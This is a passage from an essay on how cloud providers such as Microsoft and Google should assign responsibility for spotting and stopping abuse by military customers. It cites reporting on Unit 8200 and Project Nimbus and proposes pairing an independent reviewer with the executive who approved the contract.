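The people who manage a customer's account are usually the first to hear that the customer's use has changed, so they should have to report it, but they shouldn't decide what happens next. Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars from Unit 8200 over five years, and +972 Magazine reports that some of the employees on the project had served in the unit. Even honest people in that position can be slow to suspect a customer they know and like.

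Microsoft has put its human rights team in charge of re-examining what should trigger extra checks and clarifying escalation routes. The team has the advantage of having no sales target. But Microsoft hasn't said whether the team can suspend a customer or has to persuade someone who can. If it can only advise, it may struggle against a division that stands to lose a large contract.

It would be better to divide the duty between two named people. A reviewer outside sales would see the usage records, follow events in the customer's country and be able to block any expansion of the account. The executive who approved the contract would have to answer the reviewer's questions in writing and decide whether to suspend the service. The executive's duty would last as long as the contract and pass to a named successor, so that no one could treat it as finished once the contract was approved.

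An executive could do little to fulfill such a duty under the reported terms of Nimbus. According to Google's internal report, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the bid with full understanding of the risks. If Google then lacked the information to detect abuse and the right to stop it, ignorance would be a poor excuse, because Google had predicted it in its own report. Kurian would be responsible mainly for approving the bid.
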